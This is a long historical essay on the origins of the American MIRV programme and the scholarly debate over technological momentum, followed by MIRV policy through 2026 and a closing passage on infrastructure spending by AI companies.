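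The report made a milder claim than the technological imperative critics have attributed to it. According to the summary by SIPRI, which published it, political leaders could generally prevent a major weapon at any stage if they were strong enough and willing. MIRV was an exception in that summary because it was so closely tied to the rest of the arms race that it might be very difficult to control without slowing the whole race. This milder claim is also easier to reconcile with York's April 1970 testimony, in which he asked the Senate to help stop MIRV. The 1973 report ruled out only an administrative decision as a way to stop it, leaving open whether an agreement with the Soviet Union could have worked.

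York was also writing with hindsight. By August 1973 it was obvious that MIRV had survived the ABM Treaty, so its survival illustrates the claim that several reasons were each sufficient but doesn't test it.

### Leitenberg's reply

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar who had also written for SIPRI, replied at length in the mid-1980s in *The Origin of MIRV*, whose title differs from York's by one letter. He thought York's conclusion was "essentially misleading" about MIRV itself, and made three main arguments.

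The first was that the military asked for MIRV early and explicitly. Planners had counted more targets than missiles by 1961 or 1962, and by the end of 1964 the Pentagon had told both services to develop the weapon. These demands arose independently of Transtage, the stage that could release several satellites, though at about the same time. York himself had stressed that Transtage's designers had no weapon in mind. Leitenberg wrote that a successful satellite dispenser might help persuade doubters that a MIRV would work, but could not give anyone a reason to want one.

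York had devoted five and a half pages to Transtage and only a little more than five to Poseidon and Minuteman III together. He also cited none of Ted Greenwood's, Ronald Tammen's or Harvey Sapolsky's detailed studies of the decisions. This second complaint is a little unfair, because Greenwood's study first appeared in the same month as York's report and Tammen's book came out that year. York could have used Sapolsky's 1972 book on Polaris.

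The early date of a requirement does not show that the need for MIRV came before the means to build it. Livermore's forecast of the warheads it could build had already shaped the Air Force's revised plan of January 1963, so the formal requirement reflected the laboratory's view of what was possible. Leitenberg concedes in his conclusion that the study did not try to compare the "push" from developers with the "pull" from users, which is the comparison needed to resolve the dispute with York.

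Leitenberg's second argument was that deployment is a separate decision from development. York's final sentence treats the two as one step. It refers to MIRVs "developed on ICBMs", which Leitenberg took to be a misprint for "deployed". Leitenberg answered that decisions to deploy are too important and too visible to leave out. The Air Force put MIRVs on only 550 of its 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and later gave only 300 of those a more powerful warhead. Feasibility alone does not easily explain why it stopped there.

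In *Conclusion*, Leitenberg writes that MIRV differed from routine programmes in one significant way: officials made all the decisions about it in secret, including the decision to buy it. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about visibility. Between 1964 and 1966, insiders could see that they were making a choice, but most members of Congress could not see it until the Air Force was already flying the missile.

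Leitenberg anticipated another objection, that officials may already have intended to deploy MIRV when they approved its development. If so, he said, political decisions mattered even more, because politicians had made the important one earlier. He was right that political decisions were the cause, but a decision made that early would have left little chance to intervene at the deployment stage.

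The third argument was that the Soviet Union had used similar technology in its early Venus probes but built no MIRV from it for years. The comparison is weak evidence. It is also a surprising choice, since Leitenberg thought that Soviet weapons programmes had several times shown more of a technological imperative than American ones. A review of Arbatov and Dvorkin's work in South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series* suggests a better test, which is whether the Soviet political decision came before or after engineers had the capability.

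### Scientists who propose and governments that pay

Leitenberg was arguing against a school of thought as well as against York. Solly Zuckerman, the chief scientific adviser to Britain's defence ministry from 1960 to 1966, had written that new weapons begin with technicians in laboratories, and that military chiefs mostly pass on what the technicians want. *Conclusion* calls this "fatuous", because governments hire the scientists to do exactly this work.

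Leitenberg's best example is President Eisenhower, who warned in his farewell address that a "scientific-technological elite" might capture public policy. Eisenhower had enlarged this group himself through his administration's decision to rely more on science and less on numbers of men, which he announced in November 1957, about three years before the address.

However, a government that pays for a laboratory doesn't choose every weapon the laboratory proposes, and later governments inherit the laboratory. The Eisenhower example fits Hughes's theory of momentum rather well, because a deliberate choice created an organisation that then put pressure on later officials.

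The physicist Kosta Tsipis took a position between Zuckerman's and Leitenberg's. Under what he called the "building-block" principle, weapons often appear when several seemingly unrelated technologies mature at about the same time. The Polaris submarine combined a small nuclear reactor with inertial guidance, and the modern cruise missile combined miniature electronics with a small, efficient jet engine. In Tsipis's view, leaders seldom order a weapon from scratch. Instead, they choose which available systems to fund, how generously and when, so he thought anyone who cares about arms control has to get involved at that early point. Leitenberg did not think orders from the top were rare, and cited the atomic and hydrogen bombs, but MIRV is more like Tsipis's examples than like the atomic bomb.

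Leitenberg also collected weapons whose histories contradict the imperative:

- **The air-launched cruise missile.** Richard Garwin recalled pushing for it from the mid-1960s, while the Air Force kept cancelling it because it threatened the B-1 bomber. The Carter administration bought it when it decided not to buy the B-1.
- **The B-1.** Engineers developed it, Carter cancelled it, and Reagan brought it back. The Air Force and the civilians in the Pentagon had been fighting over bombers of this kind since the early 1960s.
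- **Space-based missile defence.** On the morning of the 1983 speech in which Reagan called for it, Pentagon officials were telling a Senate committee that such technology was a long way off and not very promising. A programme manager who was asked whether he needed more money said that he had quite enough.

In the first case a service held back a feasible weapon for about ten years, and in the last a president demanded a weapon that his experts could not supply. These examples refute the strict imperative, but not York's narrower claim that MIRV was exceptional.

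One of Leitenberg's other case studies even supports York's first claim. In the early 1960s the Pentagon's senior civilians rejected ambitious plans for weapons to destroy satellites. Engineers continued the work at a low level, much of the time under the budget for missile defence research, and eventually made a new anti-satellite programme possible between 1976 and 1982. Development continued despite the rejection, as York would have expected, but it took more than ten years to lead to a new programme.

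Leitenberg accepted that the United States might have deployed MIRVs eventually anyway, but he thought this would have been because somebody sooner or later proposed the same military requirements. "Technology supplies the means, not the reasons," he concluded. But York's second claim was also about reasons, since the arguments for deployment were military and political. The two men disagreed more about who was responsible than about what would have happened. Leitenberg thought people liked the technological imperative because it was politically "cleaner" and let them avoid saying that officials wanted to destroy more Soviet targets. He noted that York had treated that subject very cautiously.

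### Tammen and the length of the target list

If officials wanted MIRVs to hit more targets, the explanation for building them depends largely on where those targets came from. Ronald Tammen looked to strategy for an explanation in *MIRV and the Arms Race: An Interpretation of Defense Strategy*. *Conclusion* cites the book, along with those by Greenwood and Sapolsky, as evidence that policymakers explicitly wanted the weapon.

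Tammen found that planners added unimportant targets because they expected MIRVs, which makes this harder to interpret. A target list that grows because more warheads are coming cannot be an independent reason to build them. The shortage Foster described predated MIRV's approval, so it could have been a real reason for the first few hundred warheads, but it is a much worse reason for the last few thousand.

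A study that Nixon ordered on limited nuclear options found that for many years "employment policy has had little influence on acquisition policy", meaning that plans for using nuclear weapons had had little effect on which weapons the government bought. Brendan Green and Austin Long quote this finding in their chapter for the book by Krepon and colleagues.

Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, divides nuclear strategy into four levels: what officials declare in public, what weapons they buy, how they station their forces and how they plan to use them. The levels need not agree, which helps to explain why historians of MIRV can cite good documents for opposite conclusions. McNamara's interview in *Life* was a public declaration, the November 1964 instruction to the Navy concerned what to buy, and the target lists concerned use.

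### Production lines and budgets

The political scientist James Kurth looked for the cause of MIRV in the Pentagon's efforts to keep its contractors in production. In "The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement" (1972) and "Why We Buy the Weapons We Do" (1973), he argued that the Pentagon treats a large aerospace production line as a national asset that it cannot risk losing. When one contract runs down, the company needs another, and the easiest thing for it to make is an improved version of its last product. Kurth called this the "follow-on imperative". Lockheed went from Polaris to Poseidon and then to Trident, while Boeing went from one model of Minuteman to the next.

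The pattern is real, but it explains why new missiles were built better than why they carried multiple warheads. A company that needs work has a reason to want the next contract however many warheads the missile carries. The Navy's original successor to Polaris would have kept Lockheed busy without MIRV. The Air Staff's plan for a larger Minuteman force would have suited Boeing at least as well as Minuteman III did, since it meant building more missiles.

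Kurth's idea applies better to the firms that made payloads. General Electric could sell three re-entry vehicles for each missile instead of one. Autonetics, which had sent the Air Force an unrequested proposal for a bus, later built it. But the company waited almost two years for the full contract, and in the meantime civilian officials found their own reasons for wanting the bus.

Some production lines, such as Safeguard's, also ended without a successor. The Navy's missile office had to wait a year for its larger missile while McNamara's civilian staff decided what payload they wanted it to carry.

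Graham Allison and Frederic Morris made a broader case in "Armaments and Arms Control", a 1975 essay in the journal *Daedalus*. Allison had made the bureaucratic politics explanation well known with a book on the Cuban missile crisis. He and Morris argued that the main influences on a weapon are inside the government, including each service's idea of its own mission, the work already going on in the laboratories and the yearly contest over budgets. They contrasted this with the usual picture of a government studying its rival and choosing weapons in response.

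If Allison and Morris were right, removing a foreign threat would not by itself end a programme. The ABM Treaty of 1972 removed most of the threat that officials had used to justify MIRV, and deployment continued, as Allison and Morris would expect. But it would also have continued if Nixon and Kissinger had a strategic reason that they preferred not to state publicly, and there is good evidence that they did. The continued deployment is therefore evidence against the official justification, but it does not show whether bureaucracy or strategy was the real reason.

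The decisions of 1964 and 1965 are better evidence for internal causes. Greenwood found that different offices wanted MIRV for different purposes, as Allison and Morris would lead us to expect. But McNamara's office put the compromise together with a fairly clear idea of what it wanted, so internal bargaining and deliberate choice are less distinct here than those terms imply.

### MacKenzie on accuracy

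York's account does little to explain why warheads became smaller and guidance became better, as though this simply happens over time. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), MacKenzie argues that missile accuracy, like any other technical achievement, is not a natural or inevitable result of technological change. He traces strategic missile guidance through a series of weapons and finds ordinary pressures and politics at each stage.

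A technology can improve partly because people expect it to. If engineers, customers and officials all believe that one kind of gyroscope will win, they put their money and careers into it, and its competitors stop improving. The winner then looks as though it had been the better technology from the start. A Books and Culture review of a later book by MacKenzie describes the laser gyroscope's success in aircraft navigation as largely "the outcome of a self-fulfilling prophecy".

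The guidance of American submarine missiles is a good test of these ideas. Engineers began advanced development of star-sighting guidance for Poseidon in 1968, but senators objected and the programme ended in 1970. In September 1971 officials approved the missile programme that became Trident I, which had a new star-sighting system. Trident I began to replace Poseidon at the end of the decade.

York could cite this as a barrier that development went round in less than two years. But it did not go round by itself. The Navy's missile office still did not want to build weapons for attacking silos, so the Pentagon's civilians disguised their demand for accuracy as a demand for range. They required Trident I to be as accurate at 4,000 nautical miles as Poseidon was at 2,000. If errors grow in proportion to distance, such a missile would be twice as accurate as Poseidon over Poseidon's own range.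 Its warheads also had a yield of 100 kilotons, compared with 40, so by the lethality rule each would be

$$2^2 \times \left(\tfrac{100}{40}\right)^{2/3} \approx 7.4$$

times as lethal against a silo at that shorter range. MacKenzie's approach explains this episode well, because it shows which people and offices had to act before the "natural" improvement happened.

The Soviet Union is harder for MacKenzie to explain. Its design bureaus, ministries and armed forces were organised very differently from their American counterparts, yet they also ended up with accurate MIRVs. *The Origin of MIRV* lists the research this took, including new materials for nose cones, satellites that measured irregularities in the Earth's gravity, and devices for tracking stars. Soviet engineers did this work later than the Americans, but they still had to do all of it themselves. If institutions determine the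 path a technology takes, we might expect such different institutions to have developed different technology. But Soviet leaders were watching the United States and wanted to match it, so both countries had the same goal.

MacKenzie's case also weakens York's argument less than it might seem. He shows that people created the path to greater missile accuracy, whereas York was asking whether an official could have stopped them. That can be as hard as changing a law of nature if enough people, in enough offices, have jobs that depend on the result.

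### Green and Long: foreign politics against domestic resistance

In their 2016 chapter for Krepon and colleagues, Green and Long argue that domestic forces more often hindered than helped weapons with "hard-target kill", the ability to destroy missile silos and other protected targets. They call domestic explanations for this ability "much overstated", including the common view that the armed services, the arms industry and hawkish politicians combined to push for it.

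The Air Force wanted to destroy silos, but it wanted bombers more. At the end of the Ford administration it campaigned for the B-1 and gave a lower priority to the MX missile, which was far better at attacking silos. Senator Barry Goldwater, a reserve Air Force officer who supported the bomber, then agreed with congressional opponents of MX that he would support a ban on putting the missile in silos if they supported the B-1. Because nobody could agree on a better place to put MX, the deal delayed it for seven more years.

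Most Navy officers saw missile submarines as a distraction from conventional naval warfare and feared that Poseidon would take money from shipbuilding. Paul Nitze, the Secretary of the Navy, had to bring in outside pressure to get Poseidon approved. The missile office then allied with doves in Congress to keep the star-sighting system off the missile.

If the services and Congress so often obstructed these weapons, someone else must have wanted them. Green and Long argue that presidents and their senior advisers did, because of how other countries would react to the nuclear balance. Some of their best evidence comes from James Schlesinger, who told Kissinger privately that he had never believed the argument that Minuteman was vulnerable. He still wanted better weapons, because "Simple people look at the difference in numbers and see us behind." Nixon also worried that allies would be frightened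 if the United States appeared to be second. These remarks are hard to dismiss as public relations, because the speakers were admitting in private that the military case was weak.

Some officials also hoped that accurate missiles would limit damage to the United States in a war. Schlesinger's 1974 guidance to war planners required them to assign at least one warhead to every Soviet ICBM site in an attack by undamaged American forces, which in practice means a first strike.

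The argument about appearances explains why the United States wanted some visible advantage better than it explains why it chose accuracy. Foreigners can count missiles and estimate how much a missile can lift, but they cannot easily see how accurate it is. A government that mainly wanted to look strong might have done better to buy more missiles, or larger ones. Green and Long could answer that arms control agreements had limited the number of launchers, and that Schlesinger announced the improvements in public. Even so, limiting damage is the more natural motive for choosing accuracy.

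Green and Long's argument also relies on how they divide the domestic from the international. They count resistance by the Air Force and Navy as domestic, but treat pressure from the White House and the Secretary of Defense's office mostly as a response to the outside world. McNamara's office, however, was also involved in domestic disputes over the budget, the number of Minuteman missiles and the Army's missile defence. Resistance by the services doesn't refute the bureaucratic explanation either, because bargaining involves parties who want different things. Green and Long quote an account in which the civilians had to win over the rest of the Air Force or buy it off.

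Some of the examples in their chapter point the other way:

- Kissinger remarked that the military had stopped complaining about SALT once it "figured out how SALT could get them a bigger military establishment".
- The Joint Chiefs did not endorse SALT II until a week after the public announcement that the government would buy MX.
- Secretary of State Cyrus Vance dropped his opposition to MX after deciding that the Senate would not approve SALT II without it.

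Krepon adds that Nixon and Kissinger expected "firestorms in the Pentagon and on Capitol Hill" if they gave up MIRVs. Domestic politics could evidently slow improvements in accuracy and also make it hard for a president to abandon a weapon that already existed.

Njolstad had studied much the same period in 1994 and also concluded that bureaucratic politics and breakthroughs in offensive weapons were not the main reasons the United States returned to seeking superiority after the mid-1970s. But he named a conservative shift in American society as one of three main causes, alongside fear of Soviet forces and progress in missile defence and command systems. He called these conclusions tentative because many archives were still closed. Green and Long had more documents but did not show that public opinion was unimportant.

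The largest limitation is that Green and Long's evidence comes mainly from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. For 1964 and 1965, when McNamara and Harold Brown approved MIRV, Green and Long rely mainly on Greenwood, who shows that civilians pushed for it and many officers resisted, but not that foreign perceptions motivated the civilians. Later archival books, such as James Cameron's *The Double Game* (2018) and John Maurer's *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), concentrate on missile defence and the arms talks. Ruchonnet's history remains the most useful source for the early 1960s, but according to the National Security Archive, censors cut the appendix containing its notes even more heavily than the main text.

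### The explanations against the same facts

The table compares six explanations with four facts: when officials approved MIRV, who resisted it, who paid for it, and what happened after the 1972 treaty removed the stated reason for building it.

| Explanation | Approval in 1964–65 | Resistance | Money | After 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions and reasons converged | Fits: most of the parts existed or were on the way | Explains why it failed, but not why it changed the design | Fits: separate programmes paid for the parts | Fits: other reasons remained |
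| Production lines needed successors | Explains new missiles, not MIRV | Does not explain why the Air Staff preferred more missiles | Fits: firms paid for their own studies of the bus | Fits: production continued |
| Offices bargained | Fits well | Fits well: objectors got changes | Fits: each service got its own re-entry vehicle | Fits, but so do the others |
| Officials had an explicit military need | Fits, though laboratories influenced the requirement | Fits: civilians overruled officers | Fits from late 1964 | Fits if the need was more targets |
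| Institutions made the technical path | Fits, but would fit other dates too | Fits well, especially for accuracy | Fits | Says little |
| Leaders feared foreign perceptions | Little evidence | Fits the 1970s | Fits the 1970s | Fits well |

The events of 1972, in the last column, help least in choosing between the explanations, although people cite them more than any others. They fit almost every theory except a simple reaction to Soviet defences. Resistance is more informative, because Strategic Air Command's preference for large warheads and Admiral Smith's dislike of accuracy requirements both affected what the United States built. Neither should have mattered if technology alone had been driving the programme.

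It is also worth asking what evidence would prove each explanation wrong:

- **Convergence** would be in trouble if McNamara had come close to refusing MIRV and nobody had been ready to continue without him. No such document has come to light, but the cruise missile shows that one service could hold up a feasible weapon for years.
- **Production lines** would matter less if new contracts came at random, with no connection to the end of old ones. A single closure such as Safeguard's is not enough to show this.
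- **Bargaining** would fail if McNamara had conceded nothing to get the services' support, but the Navy got several concessions.
- **Explicit need** would be undermined by proof that the Air Force wrote its requirements to match what the laboratories were already offering. The use of Livermore's forecast comes close to this for the size of the warheads, but not for the shortage of missiles.
- **Institutional paths** are the hardest to refute, because every weapon passes through some institution. The theory says more when it predicts that a particular laboratory or service will neglect an improvement that others could make.
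- **Foreign perceptions** would lose force if leaders had pursued accuracy just as hard when they thought no ally or rival would ever find out about it.

In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Matthew Evangelista suggested that explanations of this kind describe different stages and political conditions, so none has to be right all the time. This fits MIRV quite well. Engineers had most of the parts by about 1962 from several unrelated programmes, civilians in the Pentagon assembled a coalition in 1964 and 1965, and by 1972 Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep a lead they could show to others.

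An early political decision about cost also influenced the direction that momentum took in the later stages. Ruchonnet's history, *MIRV A Brief History Minuteman* (1976), observes that once McNamara had limited the number of missiles, most of the pressure to improve the land-based force went into changing the payload.

A theory of stages can explain almost anything, though, unless it predicts which cause will be strongest at each stage. Hughes's version of momentum does predict that opponents will have more effect early in a programme than late. The Navy had loosened its accuracy requirement early on just by getting a word changed, whereas the campaign in Congress against the MIRV tests failed in 1969. Senators did stop Poseidon's star-sighting guidance, which had been in advanced development for only about a year. That fits Hughes's prediction, since the guidance programme was younger than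 MIRV, although Nixon also cared much more about keeping MIRV.

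## 1991 to 2026: countries that removed MIRVs and countries that adopted them late

In January 1993 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed a treaty that banned MIRVs on all American and Russian land-based missiles. The treaty never took effect, but the United States removed its land-based MIRVs anyway, finishing in 2014, and kept the ones on its submarines. Hughes's theory would instead lead us to expect that MIRVs were harder to give up in the 1990s, after twenty years in service, than in 1969. China and India each had much of the technology for years before they tested or deployed a MIRV.

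### The treaty that would have banned them

The treaty, START II, gave both countries until 2003 to get rid of every ICBM with more than one warhead. It also limited each country to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads, of which up to 1,750 could be on submarines. Submarine missiles could still carry several warheads each. Defenders of this exception usually argued that an enemy who cannot find a submarine has no reason to strike early at the warheads inside it.

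The ban would have affected Russia much more than the United States. In 1980 the Soviet Union had 5,630 warheads on about 1,400 land-based missiles, and more than half of those warheads were on the ten-warhead SS-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The United States kept most of its missile warheads at sea, where the treaty allowed them. Russia, whose economy had collapsed, would have had to destroy every SS-18 and then build hundreds of single-warhead missiles to reach its permitted number of warheads.

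The US Senate approved START II in January 1996. The Russian parliament put off its vote until April 2000, and then approved the treaty only on conditions that tied it to the survival of the ABM Treaty. In June 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty to build defences against countries such as North Korea. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

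This is a clearer case of action and reaction than the American response to Galosh, since Russia had said in advance what it would do and then did it within a day. The case is imperfect because many Russian legislators had disliked the treaty for years because of its cost, and the American withdrawal gave them a respectable reason to drop it. Still, Russia kept its MIRVs because of a dispute about missile defence and a shortage of money for replacements, neither of which is much like the technological imperative.

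### One warhead in each silo

The failure of START II left the United States free to keep its land-based MIRVs, but in 2005 the Air Force withdrew the last of its fifty Peacekeepers, the ten-warhead missiles once called MX. In 2010 the Obama administration decided to put a single warhead on every Minuteman III. The Pentagon said in its policy review that this would make the nuclear balance more stable by "reducing the incentives for either side to strike first".

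An attacker who aims two warheads at each of 400 silos uses 800 warheads. The attack destroys at most 1,200 warheads if each silo's missile carries three, but only 400 if each carries one.

By 2010 this was a fairly easy decision. The Air Force had 450 Minuteman IIIs with 550 warheads, so at least 350 of the missiles must already have carried only one. The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed that April, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, so removing a warhead from a silo left room for another on a submarine. The Navy's Trident II missile was also accurate enough to attack silos, a role that Admiral Levering Smith had tried to avoid for Poseidon. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that the White House had sent the Senate a plan for up to 420 single-warhead ICBMs and 240 submarine missiles.

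Russia kept its land-based MIRVs. It had 331 working ICBMs with about 1,100 warheads, and in the same year it began to deploy the Yars, a new mobile missile with several warheads. The United States therefore gave up land-based MIRVs unilaterally, a step the House subcommittee had refused to recommend in 1969.

The Air Force took the extra warheads off the last Minuteman III in June 2014, but it kept the means to put them back. Parrish reports in *DOD Officials Update Congress on Nuclear Weapons Program* that Elaine Bunn, a Pentagon policy official, testified that the new force would preserve a "just-in-case upload capability" on land, at sea and in the air. It would also include fifty "warm" silos, empty but still working.

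The submarines changed much less. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), an annual survey in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, estimates that the United States had about 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles in February 2026. Minuteman missiles carried 400 of them, which leaves about 970, or roughly 70 percent, still on MIRVed submarine missiles.

The Minuteman decision shows that a country can take MIRVs out of service. It is weaker evidence that a country will give up the ability to deploy them. The removal also did little to test Hughes's idea of technological momentum, because it closed no missile base and ended no major contract.

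### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits for a year if the United States did too. President Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty instead. A few days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

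For the first time in decades, no treaty prevented the United States from putting the warheads back, and several groups had been calling for this. In 2023, a bipartisan congressional commission recommended a range of options for enlarging the arsenal. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative research organisation, wanted two more warheads on every Minuteman III by March 2026, and wanted the Navy to reopen the four missile tubes it had closed on each submarine to comply with New START. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), whose researchers include former Pentagon officials, estimated how many warheads the missiles could carry. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, which warns against adding warheads, gives lower figures for Minuteman.

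| | Warheads on Minuteman III | Warheads on submarines |
|---|---|---|
| In place, February 2026 | 400 | about 970 |
| Federation of American Scientists: possible | up to 800 | about 1,400, or 1,800 with every missile full |
| National Institute for Public Policy: possible | about 1,000 | about 1,626 |
| Heritage Foundation: proposed | 1,200 | no figure |

The federation's figure for Minuteman is lower because it thinks only about half of the missiles have a type of re-entry vehicle that can be loaded in threes. (Two hundred missiles with three warheads each and two hundred with one make 800, and refilling the fifty empty silos would add a few more.) If that is right, the Heritage Foundation asked for more than the Air Force could supply, and wanted it within about a year. The federation's main figure for submarines is below the maximum because a full missile is awkward to use, since a commander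 cannot fire just two warheads from a missile that holds eight.

The advocates' main reason is China. American planners now think they may have to deter two large nuclear powers at once, and more targets call for more warheads, as they did in 1962. Mark Schneider and Keith Payne of the National Institute also argued, according to The Washington Times (2025), that American reductions and the growth of other countries' forces had badly weakened deterrence. The title of their report describes adding warheads as "low-cost", and low cost was much of MIRV's appeal to McNamara. In *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, written for the American Enterprise Institute in October, Balzer (2026) said the administration would be right to add warheads and suggested that adversaries' own views of multiple-warhead ICBMs might be another reason to do so.

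Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could sprint ahead if the Americans started such a race. The federation estimates that Russia could add 600 to 700 warheads to its missiles and that the United States could realistically add 800 to 900, so her warning depends on Russia being faster. This is plausible, because the federation expects that loading the American submarines would take many months, as each has to return to port, and that reloading Minuteman would compete for staff with a modernisation programme that is already late.

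The armed forces were willing but did not publicly press for a decision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* quotes General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, as saying that any specific plans would have to come from the president and the secretary of defense. Congress had already provided $62 million to convert the submarine tubes, starting in March 2026.

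On 3 March, less than a month after the treaty expired, the Air Force fired a Minuteman III with two unarmed re-entry vehicles. Air Force Global Strike Command's *GT 255* (2026) states that the command had scheduled the launch years earlier, and "Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles", in *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, calls such tests unusual but not unheard of. The launch was therefore not necessarily a first step towards reloading, but it shows that the Air Force had kept its ability to use MIRVs through twelve years with none on alert.

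Later that month, Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear deterrence, told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon was conducting a "nuclear strategy review". Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, reports that the review would examine whether existing forces were sufficient against both China and Russia. It had not appeared by August, when the Arms Control Association published *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

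By late November the United States had announced no decision to add warheads. In *The 700 Club*, Jeffrey Lewis (2026) still expected China's growth to lead to one eventually. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no limits on weapons.

For those nine months, the missiles, the warheads and the legal freedom to combine them were all available, and influential people wanted to combine them, but no decision to do so had been announced. The hardware did not force the choice, and the delay seems to have more to do with an unfinished review, a crowded maintenance schedule and a president who wanted a deal. Nine months is a short time, though, and a decision could come at any point.

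Lewis proposes that each of the three countries promise to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. All three are below that now, and countries can count these weapons by satellite, without inspectors. Lewis argues that increases are hard to stop once governments have written them into their programmes, so he wants a limit before that happens. His argument is close to Hughes's view. He acknowledges that the proposal would not limit warheads. The Interim Agreement of 1972 left the same gap.

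### China's long wait

In September 1981 one Chinese rocket put three satellites into orbit. That year China also began to deploy the DF-5, a liquid-fuelled ICBM large enough to carry several warheads. The Pentagon first reported MIRVs on the DF-5 in 2015.

Part of this 34-year gap was technical. Releasing satellites is much easier than aiming warheads, and China was still testing smaller warheads until it stopped nuclear tests in 1996. But it still waited almost twenty years after that. The United States, which had to invent MIRV, took about eight years from first discussing it to deploying it.

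In a chapter of the 2016 book by Krepon and colleagues, Lewis concludes that China pursued MIRVs mainly to demonstrate technical mastery, not to destroy enemy silos. Chinese leaders had preferred to improve their weapons without greatly increasing their number. China's long delay is hard to reconcile with a technological imperative, but the motive Lewis describes, building a weapon to prove that one can, is the motive that such an imperative assumes. It also resembles the "technological virtuosity" that York saw in American engineers.

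Lewis also warned in 2016 that Chinese policy could change if relations with the United States became turbulent or the missile force gained more independence. At the time, outside analysts estimated that China had about 260 warheads. In 2026 the head of U.S. Strategic Command said it had more than 600, and Lewis writes that China is on course to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

MIRVs account for little of this growth so far. Lewis counts about 400 Chinese ICBMs, up to 72 submarine missiles and about 20 heavy bombers, or roughly 492 missiles and bombers. If each has one warhead, little more than 100 of the 600 warheads are left to serve as second or third warheads, and some of those must belong to shorter-range missiles. This estimate is rough because the Pentagon's total of 600 is a minimum and some missiles may not have warheads in peacetime. China has also dug hundreds of new silos. McNamara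 bought MIRVs to avoid buying more missiles, whereas China has bought both and put most of its effort into missiles.

Even if China was merely slow to adopt MIRVs, as a defender of the technological imperative could argue, a theory that allows a delay of twenty or thirty years can't be used to predict when a government will deploy a weapon or in what numbers, which is what its rivals most need to know.

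### India's scientists and the government's approval

In the same book, Rajesh Basrur and Jaganath Sankaran predicted more definitely that India would field MIRVs, because of technological momentum and because its political leaders defer to the defence scientists who develop its missiles. They called the move "slow and unstoppable" in their chapter's title. They also cited China's modernisation as a cause, but doubted that India would turn to counterforce or build many more warheads.

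India first tested an Agni-5 missile with MIRVs on 11 March 2024, according to the defence news site Quwa, which counts three MIRV-related tests by May 2026. In the latest, on 8 May, the missile sent its payloads to targets spread across a large area of the Indian Ocean. *India conducts successful flight trial of advanced variant of Agni missile* (News On AIR, 2026) reports that the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, congratulated the army, industry and the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government agency that designs the missiles.

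Basrur and Sankaran were right that India would develop MIRVs slowly. In February 2017 India's space agency put 104 satellites into orbit with one rocket, using the kind of technology that York thought had made the American MIRV program so hard to stop, but India did not test a MIRV until seven years later. Basrur and Sankaran predicted that India would put MIRVs into service, and the tests do not show that it has.

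It is harder to say whether they were right about the cause, because a programme driven by fear of China would have produced the same tests as one driven by ambitious engineers. It is even harder to judge whether the programme was "unstoppable", since no Indian government seems to have tried to stop it.

Pakistan tested its Ababeel missile, which it said could carry multiple warheads, in January 2017, seven years before India's first MIRV test. Krepon and colleagues had expected India to go first, with China's MIRVs encouraging India's and India's encouraging Pakistan's. Pakistan's armed forces said the missile was a response to the growth of missile defences in the region. India's defences were then still mostly experimental, so Pakistan was reacting to defences it expected India to build, or at least said it was, much as the Pentagon had reacted to expected defences in the 1960s.

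A proposed longer-range missile may better show whether India's government defers to its weapons scientists. According to MP-IDSA's *India Tests Agni-5 with MIRV Capability* (2026), Samir Kamat, the head of DRDO, has said that it is ready to test a missile with a range of more than 10,000 kilometres whenever the government approves. Many observers expected that test in May 2026, but India conducted the MIRV test instead. The Agni-5 can already reach all of China, so India has no obvious military need for the longer range. If the government approves the missile mainly because the scientists have it ready, Basrur and Sankaran's explanation will look much stronger. Years without a test would indicate that the scientists have less influence than the two scholars thought.

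## 2019 to 2026: what pushes AI companies to keep building

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each released increasingly capable AI models, while their leaders warned that the technology might become dangerous.

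The pressures on AI companies have rough counterparts in the history of MIRV, but some are much stronger now than in the 1960s. One of them, the use of AI to build better AI, hardly existed then.

### Money already spent and money promised

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. Large technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure by July 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). At the end of October, Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion in future commitments by Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Alphabet alone had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

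| Money | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Spent by July 2026 | over $1 trillion | Sunk, whatever the companies do next |
| Leases on the balance sheets, August | $285 billion | Rent due under leases already running |
| Future leases, October | $1.3 trillion | Rent due in later years, for up to 30 years |
| Other orders, October | $1.9 trillion | Equipment, construction, energy and some unrelated purchases |

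The rows come from different counts, so their sum isn't a reliable total. Bloomberg's figure leaves out existing leases and debts, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), and includes some things that have little to do with AI, such as Meta's consumer hardware.

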